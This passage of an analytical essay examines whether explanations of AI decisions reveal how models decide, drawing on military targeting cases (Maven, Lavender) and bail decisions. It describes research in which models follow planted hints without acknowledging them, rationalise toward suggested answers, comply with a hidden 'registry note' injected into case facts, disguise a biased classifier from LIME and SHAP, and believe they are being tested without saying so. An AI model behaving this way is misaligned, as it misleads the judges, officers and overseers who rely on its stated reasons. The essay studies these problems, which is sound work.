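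An explanation of the model's inner workings would probably not have revealed the error. Suppose the school's entry falsely listed it as belonging to the Revolutionary Guard's navy, a priority target, and Maven correctly ranked it highly on that basis. A perfectly faithful explanation would have given the owner, the type of site and the location, and a busy officer would have found them all sensible.

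An explanation could have helped indirectly by showing how much the ranking depended on a single database entry. An officer who saw that the ranking used no recent image might have asked for one. But she would have had to be suspicious already, and a naval building next to a naval base wouldn't have seemed suspicious.

A justification would have failed too if its author had taken the entry at face value. A lawyer could have written a good memo on why an enemy naval base is a lawful target. But a building's current use matters under the law of war, so a stricter justification would have had to cite recent evidence of military use. Anyone looking for that evidence would have had a good chance of finding children in the yard. According to the summary of CNN's reporting, an image from December 2025 showed people playing there.

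A provenance record showing when the data was last verified might have caught the error, because the problem was the data's age. But if CNN's reporting is right, commanders already had something close to such a record, at least for the target list as a whole, and went ahead anyway.

A general warning is easy to ignore. If 700 of 1,000 targets carry the same notice that their data are old, nobody can tell from it which of the 700 is a school. The analyst's 2019 note was about this specific building. A record showing that note alongside the database entry would have revealed a contradiction, which is much harder to ignore than an old date.

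The age of the images may not have been the whole problem. According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that the US military had used seven-year-old images, so from about 2019. But Erfan's summary of Bloomberg describes a satellite image from 2018 that already showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. If both reports are right, someone who examined even the old images with an open mind should have been able to catch the error.

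Re-checking the targets would have taken a lot of work, but it was probably feasible. If each of 1,000 targets took half an hour, 50 analysts could have re-checked them all in ten hours. (These numbers are invented, and some targets would take far longer.) Most fixed sites had been on the list for years, so analysts could have done much of this work before the war. Leaving the school building off the list for a day would also have made little military difference, since it was one building beside a base that US forces were bombing anyway.

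The strongest case for an explanation at Minab is for one that states the software's limits. If some staff believed that Maven checked for stale intelligence, one sentence telling them it didn't might have done more good than any account of its calculations. This is close to Wood's view that soldiers mainly need to know when a system will fail. Stating those limits also requires the developer and the army to agree on who checks the data. Palantir says this wasn't its job at Minab, and some users apparently thought the software was doing it.

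Provenance records wouldn't catch every targeting error. Crootof (2026) compares Minab with a US strike in Afghanistan in August 2021, which killed 10 civilians, seven of them children, after American forces misidentified them. US drones had followed the targeted car for about eight hours, so the strike's provenance record would have looked excellent, with a trusted source and images only minutes old, but people misinterpreted what they saw. Requiring a written justification that addressed innocent reasons for the driver's movements might have helped.

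### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's reported use of AI in Gaza is a better case for explanations of the model itself. In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Lavender reportedly scored nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, based on patterns in their data. The officers said the army adopted Lavender's lists after checking a sample and finding that about 90% of those marked had ties to militant groups.

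An error rate of 10% would mean about 3,700 of the 37,000 were marked by mistake. Abraham's sources said they often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. They didn't have to look at the raw intelligence or find out why the system had chosen him.

The check on sex would catch some errors, because the officers assumed that militants were men. It could not catch the other mistakes that Abraham's sources described, which involved police and civil defence workers whose communications resembled those of militants, men who shared a militant's name or nickname, and people using a militant's old phone.

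Explanations and provenance records could have exposed many of these errors. If an officer had seen that a man's score depended mostly on his phone, and that nobody had confirmed the phone's owner for two years, she would have known what to check. A false entry put the school at Minab on a list, whereas Lavender, on this account, inferred from indirect signs that somebody was a militant. The system could draw a wrong conclusion from accurate signs, so a reviewer had to know which signs it had used.

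Explanations don't help an officer who has 20 seconds to review each name. At that speed, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At half an hour per name, 50 officers would need more than nine weeks. An army that wants the list sooner than that is choosing not to have the explanations read, however good they are.

The Israeli military rejected this account, saying it doesn't use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal criteria. Outsiders can't tell which version is true, but logs of how long each reviewer spent on a name and which files they opened would settle much of the dispute.

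A related system, the Gospel, recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that it produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 Gaza war, whereas the army had previously found about 50 a year in Gaza. The military has said that the Gospel makes recommendations to a human analyst, and that the goal is for the recommendation to match the analyst's identification completely. But a high rate of agreement could mean either that the recommendations are very good or that analysts have stopped questioning them, and only an independent check of the buildings would show which.

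### Civilian deaths after Maven's introduction

Individual mistakes don't show whether targeting software makes war more or less dangerous for civilians overall. The Intercept and Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, examined this question in a November 2026 study of civilian deaths after the US military introduced Maven. A comparison over time can reveal a pattern worth investigating, but it is weak evidence that Maven caused it. The enemy, the terrain, the rules for approving strikes and the number of people assigned to prevent civilian harm can all change over the same period.

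It also matters whether one counts total deaths or deaths per strike. Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes that kill 20 civilians, then adopts new software and carries out 1,000 strikes that kill 100. Deaths have risen fivefold, while deaths per strike have halved. The software might have made each strike safer and still have led to many more deaths, if the army could not have found 1,000 targets without it. Better explanations might reduce mistakes per strike, but they wouldn't address harm that comes from the number of strikes.

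According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are old, and the software may well have improved since then. Recognising a truck in an image is also a different task from noticing that a database entry is out of date.

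Comparing similar strikes with and without Maven would provide better evidence. Outsiders can't do this because even the number of strikes that used its algorithms is classified. The Pentagon could do it if it assessed the results of each strike. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries can't say whether their AI tools make things better or worse unless they carry out such assessments. He added that militaries don't get features that would prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

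## Do explanations produced after the fact show how a model decided?

An officer reviewing a name on a list like Lavender's would want to know which signs raised the person's score. If the model is opaque, she has to rely on a post-hoc explanation, as does a defendant whose risk score comes from a neural network. Such an explanation can be calculated correctly and still not show which signs raised the score.

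### How the main methods work

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME, which fits a simple model around a single case. Suppose an opaque model rates Daniel Reyes, the burglary defendant from earlier, as high risk. LIME generates thousands of variants of him, some without the missed hearing, some without the pending charge and some without either, and runs each one through the model. It then looks for a short linear formula that comes close to the model's outputs, by minimising:

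Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f(z) is the model's output for a variant z, g(z) is the formula's output, and π(z) is a weight, larger for variants that resemble Reyes. The formula's coefficients are the explanation, perhaps 0.4 for the missed hearing and 0.1 for the pending charge.

A linear formula may fit the model badly even close to Reyes. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest showing the user a measure of the fit. Some patterns can't appear in the explanation at all. If a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", a list of important patches can't express that rule.

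SHAP adapts a rule from game theory for dividing winnings among players who worked together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the inputs as the players. SHAP starts from the model's average output, adds the facts about a person one at a time, and records how much each fact changes the expected output. The order can matter, so it averages over every possible order. The share of input i is:

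φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

There are n inputs, and the sum runs over every group S that leaves out input i. The term v(S) is the model's expected output when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the proportion of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. There are 128 groups to evaluate with seven inputs and more than 10³⁹ with 130, roughly the number COMPAS takes, so the software evaluates only a sample of them.

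Lundberg and Lee proved that, among additive methods of dividing credit between a model's inputs, only the Shapley formula has three desirable properties. The shares add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output, a missing input gets no credit, and an input's share never falls when the model changes to give that input more influence. None of these properties guarantees that changing an input with a large share would change the output.

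For images, the usual explanation is a heat map of the parts that mattered most. The simplest kind measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, a quantity called the gradient. *Grad-CAM* (2016) applies the same idea to the network's last convolutional layer, producing a coarser map of the regions that favour a particular label, such as "dog". Heat maps show where the important pixels are but not how the model interpreted them. If the map for Colonel Holt's building highlights the roof, she still doesn't know whether the model classified the taxi firm's antenna as military equipment.

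A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different result, such as "with one fewer conviction, the score would have been low". In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed giving people such explanations of automated decisions so that they could understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time, without the company having to reveal how its model works. Ideally the change is as small as possible, though they think several counterfactuals may be more useful than just the closest one. The EU's Court of Justice suggested a similar kind of explanation in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

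### Two systems with the same attribution

Two hypothetical systems flag people as high risk. The "both" system flags only people who are young and have prior convictions. The "either" system flags anyone with at least one of these traits.

| Person | "Both" system | "Either" system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither trait | 0 | 0 |
| Young only | 0 | 1 |
| Prior convictions only | 0 | 1 |
| Both traits | 1 | 1 |

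Each system flags a young man with prior convictions, and his lawyer asks for the Shapley shares, measured against a person with neither trait. With the "both" system, adding his age first changes nothing, and adding the convictions then raises the output from 0 to 1. In the opposite order, adding his age produces the whole increase. Averaged over the two orders, each trait's share is 0.5. With the "either" system, whichever trait is added first produces the whole increase, so each share is again 0.5.

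Now suppose the lawyer discovers that the convictions belong to someone else with the same name. Correcting the record clears her client under the "both" system but makes no difference under the "either" system. The shares of 0.5 were correct in both cases, but she couldn't use them to work out what would happen without the convictions. A counterfactual explanation would show her that removing either trait is enough under the "both" system, but that no single change is enough under the "either" system.

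LIME's coefficients depend on how it weights the variants. If all four kinds of person count equally, the coefficients are again 0.5 and 0.5 for each system. If the calculation leaves out the person with neither trait, who resembles the defendant least, they become 1 and 1 for the "both" system and 0 and 0 for the "either" system. The second set of coefficients answers the lawyer's question, but she would need to know which setting produced them, and she can't tell that from the coefficients alone.

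### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem affects SHAP, a similar method called Integrated Gradients, and any other method that meets two conditions. First, the credits given to the inputs must add up to the difference between the output being explained and the average output for a baseline group. Second, if the inputs affect the output independently of each other, each must get the credit it would get alone.

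Suppose a score depends only on how many hearings a person has missed, the average score is 5, and a man who has missed three gets an 8. If the credits an explanation gives to the inputs must add up to the gap between his score and the average, the missed hearings get +3. They get the same credit whether a man with two missed hearings would score 6 or 9, so the explanation doesn't tell his lawyer how his score would change if one mistaken entry were removed.

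In the theorem, a user looks at an attribution and tries to work out how the model behaves near a particular case, for instance whether the score rises or falls with an input. Her sensitivity is the chance that she recognises the behaviour when it is there, and her specificity is the chance that she correctly rules it out when it isn't. If she has to allow for any model of the relevant type, then:

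sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Flipping a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5, so no way of reading the attribution can guarantee better results than guessing. The theorem applies to models flexible enough to represent simple bent lines, which includes most neural networks, but not to linear models, for which the attributions give the right answer.

Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, because a worst-case theorem doesn't show whether explanation methods fail on ordinary models. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on data in tables, the kind courts use, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image result may be too pessimistic for heat maps, because the tests treated each pixel as a separate input and an analyst mostly cares about whole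 regions.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them by importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof checker Lean has verified the four-line core proof. Suppose two versions of a risk tool are equally accurate, but one relies mainly on the number of arrests and the other on the number of convictions, which usually rise together. A faithful ranking puts arrests first for one version and convictions first for the other. A stable ranking is the same for both versions, so it is unfaithful to at least one of them unless it puts neither input above the other, which makes it incomplete.

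This matters in court because developers retrain their models. A defendant could get the same score in March and April, but with arrests listed as the main factor the first time and convictions the second. A developer could avoid false precision by reporting the two factors as tied. *The Attribution Impossibility* includes a template for disclosing this kind of instability.

### Heat maps that barely depend on the model

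If a heat map reflects what a network has learned, it should change when the network loses that knowledge. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing the learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training examples but did no better than chance on new images.

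Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially when the researchers randomised the model's weights. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM produced almost the same maps as before. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. In its map of a junco, a small bird, the bird's shape was still visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, although the pattern of positive and negative credits no longer matched the original.

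Some of the maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using the network. A heat map can therefore look plausible without reflecting how the model decided. A randomised network might highlight the same truck outline that an analyst would naturally take as evidence that the model relied on the truck.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of these tests depend on the images used. In tasks where each picture contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backprop passed a modified version of the test. A method that fails on one dataset may therefore work on another.

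Researchers still use the randomisation test. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended it to software that finds objects in images, which is closer to what Project Maven did with drone footage. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new type of image model, and took the large change in the maps after randomisation as a sign that they highlight the regions the model uses. That conclusion seems too strong. Passing the test shows that a map depends on the model's weights, but the map could still highlight the wrong regions.

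### When the methods disagree

Most people who use explanation methods at work run more than one. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then trained a neural network on data about 4,937 defendants to predict from seven facts about each whether COMPAS would rate them as high or low risk. They used six explanation methods to rank the seven facts by importance. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings were negatively correlated for multiple defendants, meaning that facts near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other.

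Different results from two explanation methods don't prove that either method is wrong. In the two-trait example, SHAP and a narrowly focused LIME give different numbers for the same system because they measure different things. A user who hasn't decided what she wants to know has no good basis for choosing between them.

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's reputation, such as its theory or how recently it was published. Another third concerned which explanation better matched the person's intuition. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful. Picking the more intuitive explanation means choosing by plausibility, and a judge with two conflicting charts and no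 training in statistics would probably do the same.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training models so that different explanation methods agree about them more often. Users would then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. Fresz and colleagues accept agreement as a possible sign of correctness, but add that there is no established way to settle a conflict between methods.

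### A biased model with innocent explanations

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) tested whether someone could mislead these methods on purpose. The researchers used COMPAS data on 6,172 defendants to build a classifier that rated people by race alone, and then disguised it. LIME and SHAP probe a model with artificial cases that don't closely resemble real people, so a program can treat those cases differently. Similarly, the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during the tests.

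With LIME, the disguise removed race from first place in the explanation for every defendant in the test set, and an irrelevant input the researchers had invented took its place. The disguised classifier still gave each defendant the same rating as the openly racist one did. SHAP was harder to fool. Race lost first place for 84% of defendants in one version of the experiment and 67% in another, and a disguise designed for LIME didn't work on SHAP.

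Newer methods may resist this trick, and *SHLIME* (2025) proposes one defence. But an auditor could have caught this classifier without a better explanation by comparing the ratings of real defendants by race, because it rated every African-American defendant as high risk and everyone else as low risk.

### The argument from opposed interests

A developer can also get a convenient explanation without deceiving anyone. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable when the person giving the explanation and the person receiving it have opposing interests, as with loan refusals, job applications, bail and sentencing. Whoever has to explain such a decision would prefer that nobody contest it, and can usually choose the model, the explanation method, its settings and the group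 of people used for comparison.

These choices give whoever produces the explanation a lot of discretion. On a standard dataset of German loan applicants, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. All of them can be true, so a bank can pick the one that is hardest to dispute. On another dataset, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, yet their SHAP explanations could differ considerably even where the predictions matched. A bank with two equally good models could deploy the one with the more respectable explanations.

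Changing only the comparison group can shift all the credit from one input to another. Suppose someone accuses the agency that runs the "both" system of discriminating by age. If the agency compares the flagged man with young people who have no convictions, SHAP gives his convictions a share of 1 and his age a share of 0. If it compares him with older people who have convictions, his age gets 1 and his convictions get 0. Both calculations are correct, but the agency would probably show the court the first because it gives age no credit.

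Courts listen to human witnesses who have interests of their own, but lawyers can question those witnesses. Bordt and colleagues also point out that people who have to explain themselves repeatedly have a reason to be truthful, because others stop trusting them if they are caught lying. A company that sends a defendant a single chart has much less to lose.

They advise an examiner with access to the system to ignore the explanations and test the system directly. She can't tell whether the explanations have anything to do with the model unless she can run her own cases through it, and if she can do that, she no longer needs the explanations. This argument is strong, and the disguised classifier is a good example.

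Bordt and colleagues go further and say that a complicated black box has no unique true reason for its decision. This is convincing if a reason means how much each input contributed. But for a given model, there is a single answer to whether Reyes's score would fall if the missed hearing were removed and everything else stayed the same. The ambiguity is in which question to ask. Fresz and colleagues think that any type of explanation could be useful in criminal litigation, depending on what the parties are trying to establish. So the objection applies mainly to explanations that the other side has selected, and much less to a published points table, where there is nothing to select.

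An army and its contractor both want to find a targeting system's faults during development, but after a strike kills civilians, both may prefer an explanation that makes the error look reasonable. An investigator should therefore be wary of any heat map they offer to explain the model's decision, and should rerun the saved model herself.

### What the methods are good for

Post-hoc methods are much more useful to a developer looking for faults in her own model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs. Every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so the classifier learned to detect snow. They then showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including two mistakes. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned the snow or background as a possible factor. After they saw LIME's explanations, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned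 the snow.

This test was easy because the researchers had planted one obvious fault and the students had taken a course in machine learning. It also lacked a comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations, and a second look alone might have helped some students.

In another of their examples, one closer to real work, a text classifier that sorted online posts into Christian and atheist ones was right 94% of the time on its test data. LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host", that had nothing to do with religion. After people removed many such words from the training data, accuracy fell to 88.6% on the original test but rose from 57.3% to 69% on religious and atheist websites, so anyone choosing by test score alone would have picked the worse classifier.

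A developer can tolerate an explanation that is sometimes wrong, because she treats it as something to test. If LIME highlights the snow behind a husky, she can paste the husky onto a lawn and see whether the label changes. If the explanation was wrong, she loses an hour. A defendant usually can't run that experiment, and if the explanation is wrong, he may spend the hearing arguing about the wrong fact.

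Some explanations are also easy to check. Anyone who can run cases through the system can confirm a counterfactual by entering the altered case once. If the model has few inputs, they can feasibly skip the explanation and test each fact separately. If Reyes's file has seven facts and each could plausibly take ten other values, 70 runs would show how his score responds to each change made alone. Testing combinations of changes, which matter for a system like the "either" one, would take more runs.

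Images need many more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that finding out whether a model reacts to a ten-pixel watermark could take about 20,000 runs, even if the model's output never changes too abruptly. That many runs would catch over 90% of the models that do react, with no false alarms. The number grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so testing a whole photograph this way is impractical. An analyst has to choose which objects to test. She could, for instance, paint out the antenna on Holt's building and run the picture again. But the score might fall because the edited roof looks unlike any in the model's training data, so she should also paint out something irrelevant, such as a chimney, and compare the two results.

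## Do the reasons a language model writes show how it decided?

An image classifier gives Colonel Holt a label and a score, and somebody else has to work out whether the antenna affected the result. If she asks a language model why it flagged the building, it might write that the antenna, the number of active phones and the traffic at night all point to a command post. This answer is weak evidence of what caused the flag, even though it reads like testimony.

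Developers train a language model to predict text, mostly written by people, and then reward it for correct answers and for responses that people like. Neither kind of training compares the model's stated reasons with the calculation behind its answer, so a model can succeed by writing the reasons a competent person would give. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that a model writes its explanation through the same process as its answer, without separate information about how that process works.

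### Reasons written before the answer

Unlike reasons written after an answer, a chain of thought can help produce the answer, because a model writes one word or word fragment at a time and each depends on the text so far. Suppose a model is adding up the days Daniel Reyes has already spent in jail. It writes down 14, 31 and 9, then a total of 54. If someone changes the 31 to 13 before the model adds the numbers, the total will probably be 36.

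*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes earlier work in which Lanham and colleagues made edits like this on a larger scale. They cut Claude's reasoning short, paraphrased it or inserted mistakes, and found that how much the answer depended on the written steps varied substantially from task to task.

A model may also reach an answer before it writes the first step, then write steps that lead to it. *From Plausible to Actionable* points out that asking for reasons can change the answer. If a court reruns a case with an added request to explain, the reasons it gets may be for a slightly different decision from the original.

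### Planting a cue

The standard test of whether a model's stated reasons are faithful compares its answers to the same question with and without a cue that favours a particular wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer when the cue is added, researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the cue. The faithfulness rate is the share of these switches in which it does.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They gave models worked examples in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern, or questions with a suggested answer attached. These cues changed the models' answers but didn't appear in their written reasoning. In 2025, an Anthropic study by Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of cue on models trained to reason at length. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1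 did so in 39%.

Young repeated the test in 2026 on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions and the same six kinds of cue. The models switched to the suggested answer 10,276 times. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning showed that the answer depended on the cue. The table leaves out the sixth cue, reordering the options, because it produced few switches.

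| Cue | What the model read | Switches in which it acknowledged the cue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| Expert opinion | A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags on the question list this as the answer | 69.9% |
| Grading | The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Stolen key | Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this answer | 79.4% |

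The two cues that models acknowledged least often are also the ones that most resemble the contents of a court file. A prosecutor's recommendation is like the professor's opinion, and an earlier bail ruling in the same case is like the model's supposed earlier answer. Based on these figures, a model could follow either one and often write an analysis that doesn't acknowledge its influence.

Rates also differed widely between models, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the difference. Two models, both with 32 billion parameters, scored 56.3% and 81.0%, so an army or a court can't assume that a larger model gives reasons that better reflect how it decided.

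These percentages are more useful for comparing models within one study than for measuring how often a model's written reasons are truthful. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the Anthropic study and 74.8% in Young's, probably in part because Young worded the cues more explicitly. The scores also depend on the judge. A different procedure, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to three other models, gave an overall rate of 82.6% instead of 69.7%.

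Some of the switches may also have had nothing to do with the cue. Reordering the options alone produced 186 switches to the target answer. If a similar number of the 650 switches in the consistency test happened by chance, the models acknowledged the cue in about half of the switches it caused, rather than 35.5%, which would still be a poor result.

Many models now produce a long chain of thought and then a shorter answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 switches across 12 models with public weights. In 55.4% of them, the chain of thought acknowledged the cue but the visible answer did not, and in 11.8% neither did. Only about a third of the visible answers mentioned the cue. A court that kept only the visible answer would therefore lose most of the acknowledgments.

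Models also leave out important factors when nobody has planted a cue. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) estimated how much each fact in a medical question affected a model's decisions and compared this with how often its explanations mentioned that fact. In one question, the patient's mental state on arrival had by far the largest effect on Claude's answers, at 0.32, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned the patient's vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07, so a doctor reading them would have misjudged which facts had affected the answers most.

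*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested whether a model can find such faults in its own reasoning, using answers in which people had confirmed that the model took an illogical shortcut without admitting it. In a separate session, Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged all 13 of its own faulty answers. It also flagged 40 other questions, out of 69 in total, so a reviewer checking its flags would mostly have found false alarms.

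### Tests on legal questions

Lawyers often treat a named statute or precedent as evidence that a ruling follows from it. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested whether this inference holds for language models. They gave seven models the facts of a case and asked whether they showed a violation of a particular article of the European Convention on Human Rights. Then they kept the facts the same and asked about a different article.

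In one example, prison staff read a detainee's private medical letters. This plausibly violates Article 8, which protects private life, but not Article 3, which bans torture and inhuman treatment. If a model's verdict depends on the article, it should differ between the two. In the experiment, the models nearly always named the article in question, but their verdict changed between these two articles in only 31% to 59% of cases.

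An unchanged verdict can be correct, because the same facts can violate both articles or neither. Questions about confidentiality agreements give clearer evidence, because in 12 of the 30 contracts the correct answers about two different obligations differed. A model that applied the right clause correctly had to change its answer in these cases, and six models did so in 50% to 67% of them.

Sadhu and colleagues conclude that citing an authority is weak evidence that a model's verdict depends on it. That seems right, but their result doesn't prove that models ignore the authorities they cite. Suppose a model uses the clause but misreads it 30% of the time, independently for each question. When the clause is changed so that the correct answer flips, the model will change its answer if it is right both times (49%) or wrong both times (9%), for a total of 58%. The models answered 58% to 77%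 of the contract questions correctly overall, so unreliability alone could explain most of the result. A model that ignored the clause would never change its answer. Either way, a correct citation doesn't show a judge that the model applied the law correctly.

Another of their tests is weaker evidence. When they replaced a precedent's name with "Doe v. Roe" and left the rest of the text alone, the models' answers changed at most 22% of the time. A human lawyer would usually keep the same answer too, because the surrounding text contains most of what she needs.

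Rewording a question without changing its meaning altered the verdict in 14% to 23% of cases. Sadhu and colleagues also inserted a fake "registry note" into the facts, telling the model to find a violation whatever the evidence. Five models found a violation in 73% to 96% of cases, though many of those verdicts would have been the same without the note. The note changed the verdict in 19% to 41% of all cases. Someone with an interest in a case could hide a similar line in an exhibit.

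### Looking inside a model

Researchers can also examine the calculation itself. The best-known example is an addition problem in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's study of its own model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The model correctly answered that 36 + 59 is 95. When the researchers asked how, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. But the researchers found two calculations running in parallel inside the model. One estimated the answer as roughly 92. The other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to find that the answer ends in 5. Together these gave 95.

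Nobody could have found this by checking the answer, because both methods give 95. There is also no reason to think the model was hiding something. Lindsey and colleagues think it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add in a different way. Similarly, a language model might write a standard analysis of flight risk because legal texts contain many such analyses, regardless of what led it to recommend detaining Reyes.

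Individual neurons in a network usually serve many purposes, which makes them hard to interpret. To trace the calculation, the researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate much of the original using 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Many features stand for something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9. For a single prompt, the researchers then calculated which features strengthened or weakened which others. They removed the connections that mattered little and grouped similar features by hand.

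This produces a diagram of the imitation, so the researchers checked it by intervening in the original model. In a simpler example, the model wrote "Austin" to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The diagram suggested that it had first identified the state as Texas. When the researchers suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found that the "6 plus 9" features were active when the model predicted the year of a journal citation as 1995. Replacing them with "9 plus 9" features changed the year to 1998.

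Another example is closer to a judge's use of AI. The researchers gave the model a problem whose last step was to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. The model couldn't easily calculate that cosine, and the researchers told it that someone had worked out a final answer of 4. The model worked backwards from the 4, wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and presented this as an ordinary calculation. When the researchers suggested other answers, its reasoning arrived at those instead.

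A clerk who mentions which outcome the judge prefers gives a model the same kind of hint. In the Shenzhen procedure described earlier, the judge supplies the decision before the model writes the reasoning, so nobody should mistake it for an independent analysis. The risk of that mistake is greater when the preferred outcome is somewhere in the file and the reader doesn't know it.

### What interpretability research can certify

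These methods are impressive but cover only a small part of what models do. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms. The imitation network leaves some of the original calculation unexplained. The method also doesn't explain why the model attends to some words and not others, so it couldn't show why the model used the hint in the cosine problem. A bail file can run to thousands of words, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that analyzing a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort.

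An intervention can therefore provide good evidence that some factor influenced an answer, but it can't rule out other influences. If an auditor suppressed a model's features for Reyes's neighbourhood and the recommendation changed from detention to release, his lawyer would have a strong argument that the neighbourhood had influenced it. If the recommendation didn't change, the neighbourhood might still have affected it through a part of the network that the auditor couldn't see.

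When the suspected factor is written in the file, editing the file and running the case again is much easier than looking inside the model. Looking inside is more valuable for factors the model infers but doesn't mention. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents one tool for this. A language model turns the numbers inside another model into a written description, and a second language model tries to reconstruct the numbers from that description. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original.

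Anthropic used this tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. A court or an army would want to know this, since a system that recognises a test may behave differently in real use. But the tool's training directly rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction, whether or not they are accurate. The researchers confirmed their findings with other methods, and anyone using the tool on a real case would have to do the same.

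Anthropic's interpretability team has adopted more modest aims. It used to focus mainly on fully understanding how neural networks work. In the year before its 3 December update (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*), it moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, such as detecting bad behaviour that a model doesn't mention in its reasoning and finding out what caused it. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Both teams still think interpretability research is useful, but neither offers a way to certify that a model's written reasons are a complete account of its decision.

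### When written reasoning is informative

There is a good argument that a chain of thought can be useful even if it is sometimes unfaithful. A model can do only a limited amount of calculation before it writes the next word. If a task needs more steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them later, as a person does with long division. A person or program that reads the reasoning can then see part of the calculation. Young reports that Baker and colleagues have argued that a chain of thought may be highly informative for monitoring even if it doesn't perfectly match the internal calculation.

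This argument is stronger for a plan with forty steps than for a quick judgment. A model that reconciles dates across a long case file probably has to write many of them down. But it may be able to judge that Reyes is unreliable, or that a building looks military, without writing anything.

Even short explanations contain some real information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what a model will do in similar cases. They gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Other models then had to predict the first model's answer about a slightly different patient, with and without its explanation of the original answer. The measure of success was:

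(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

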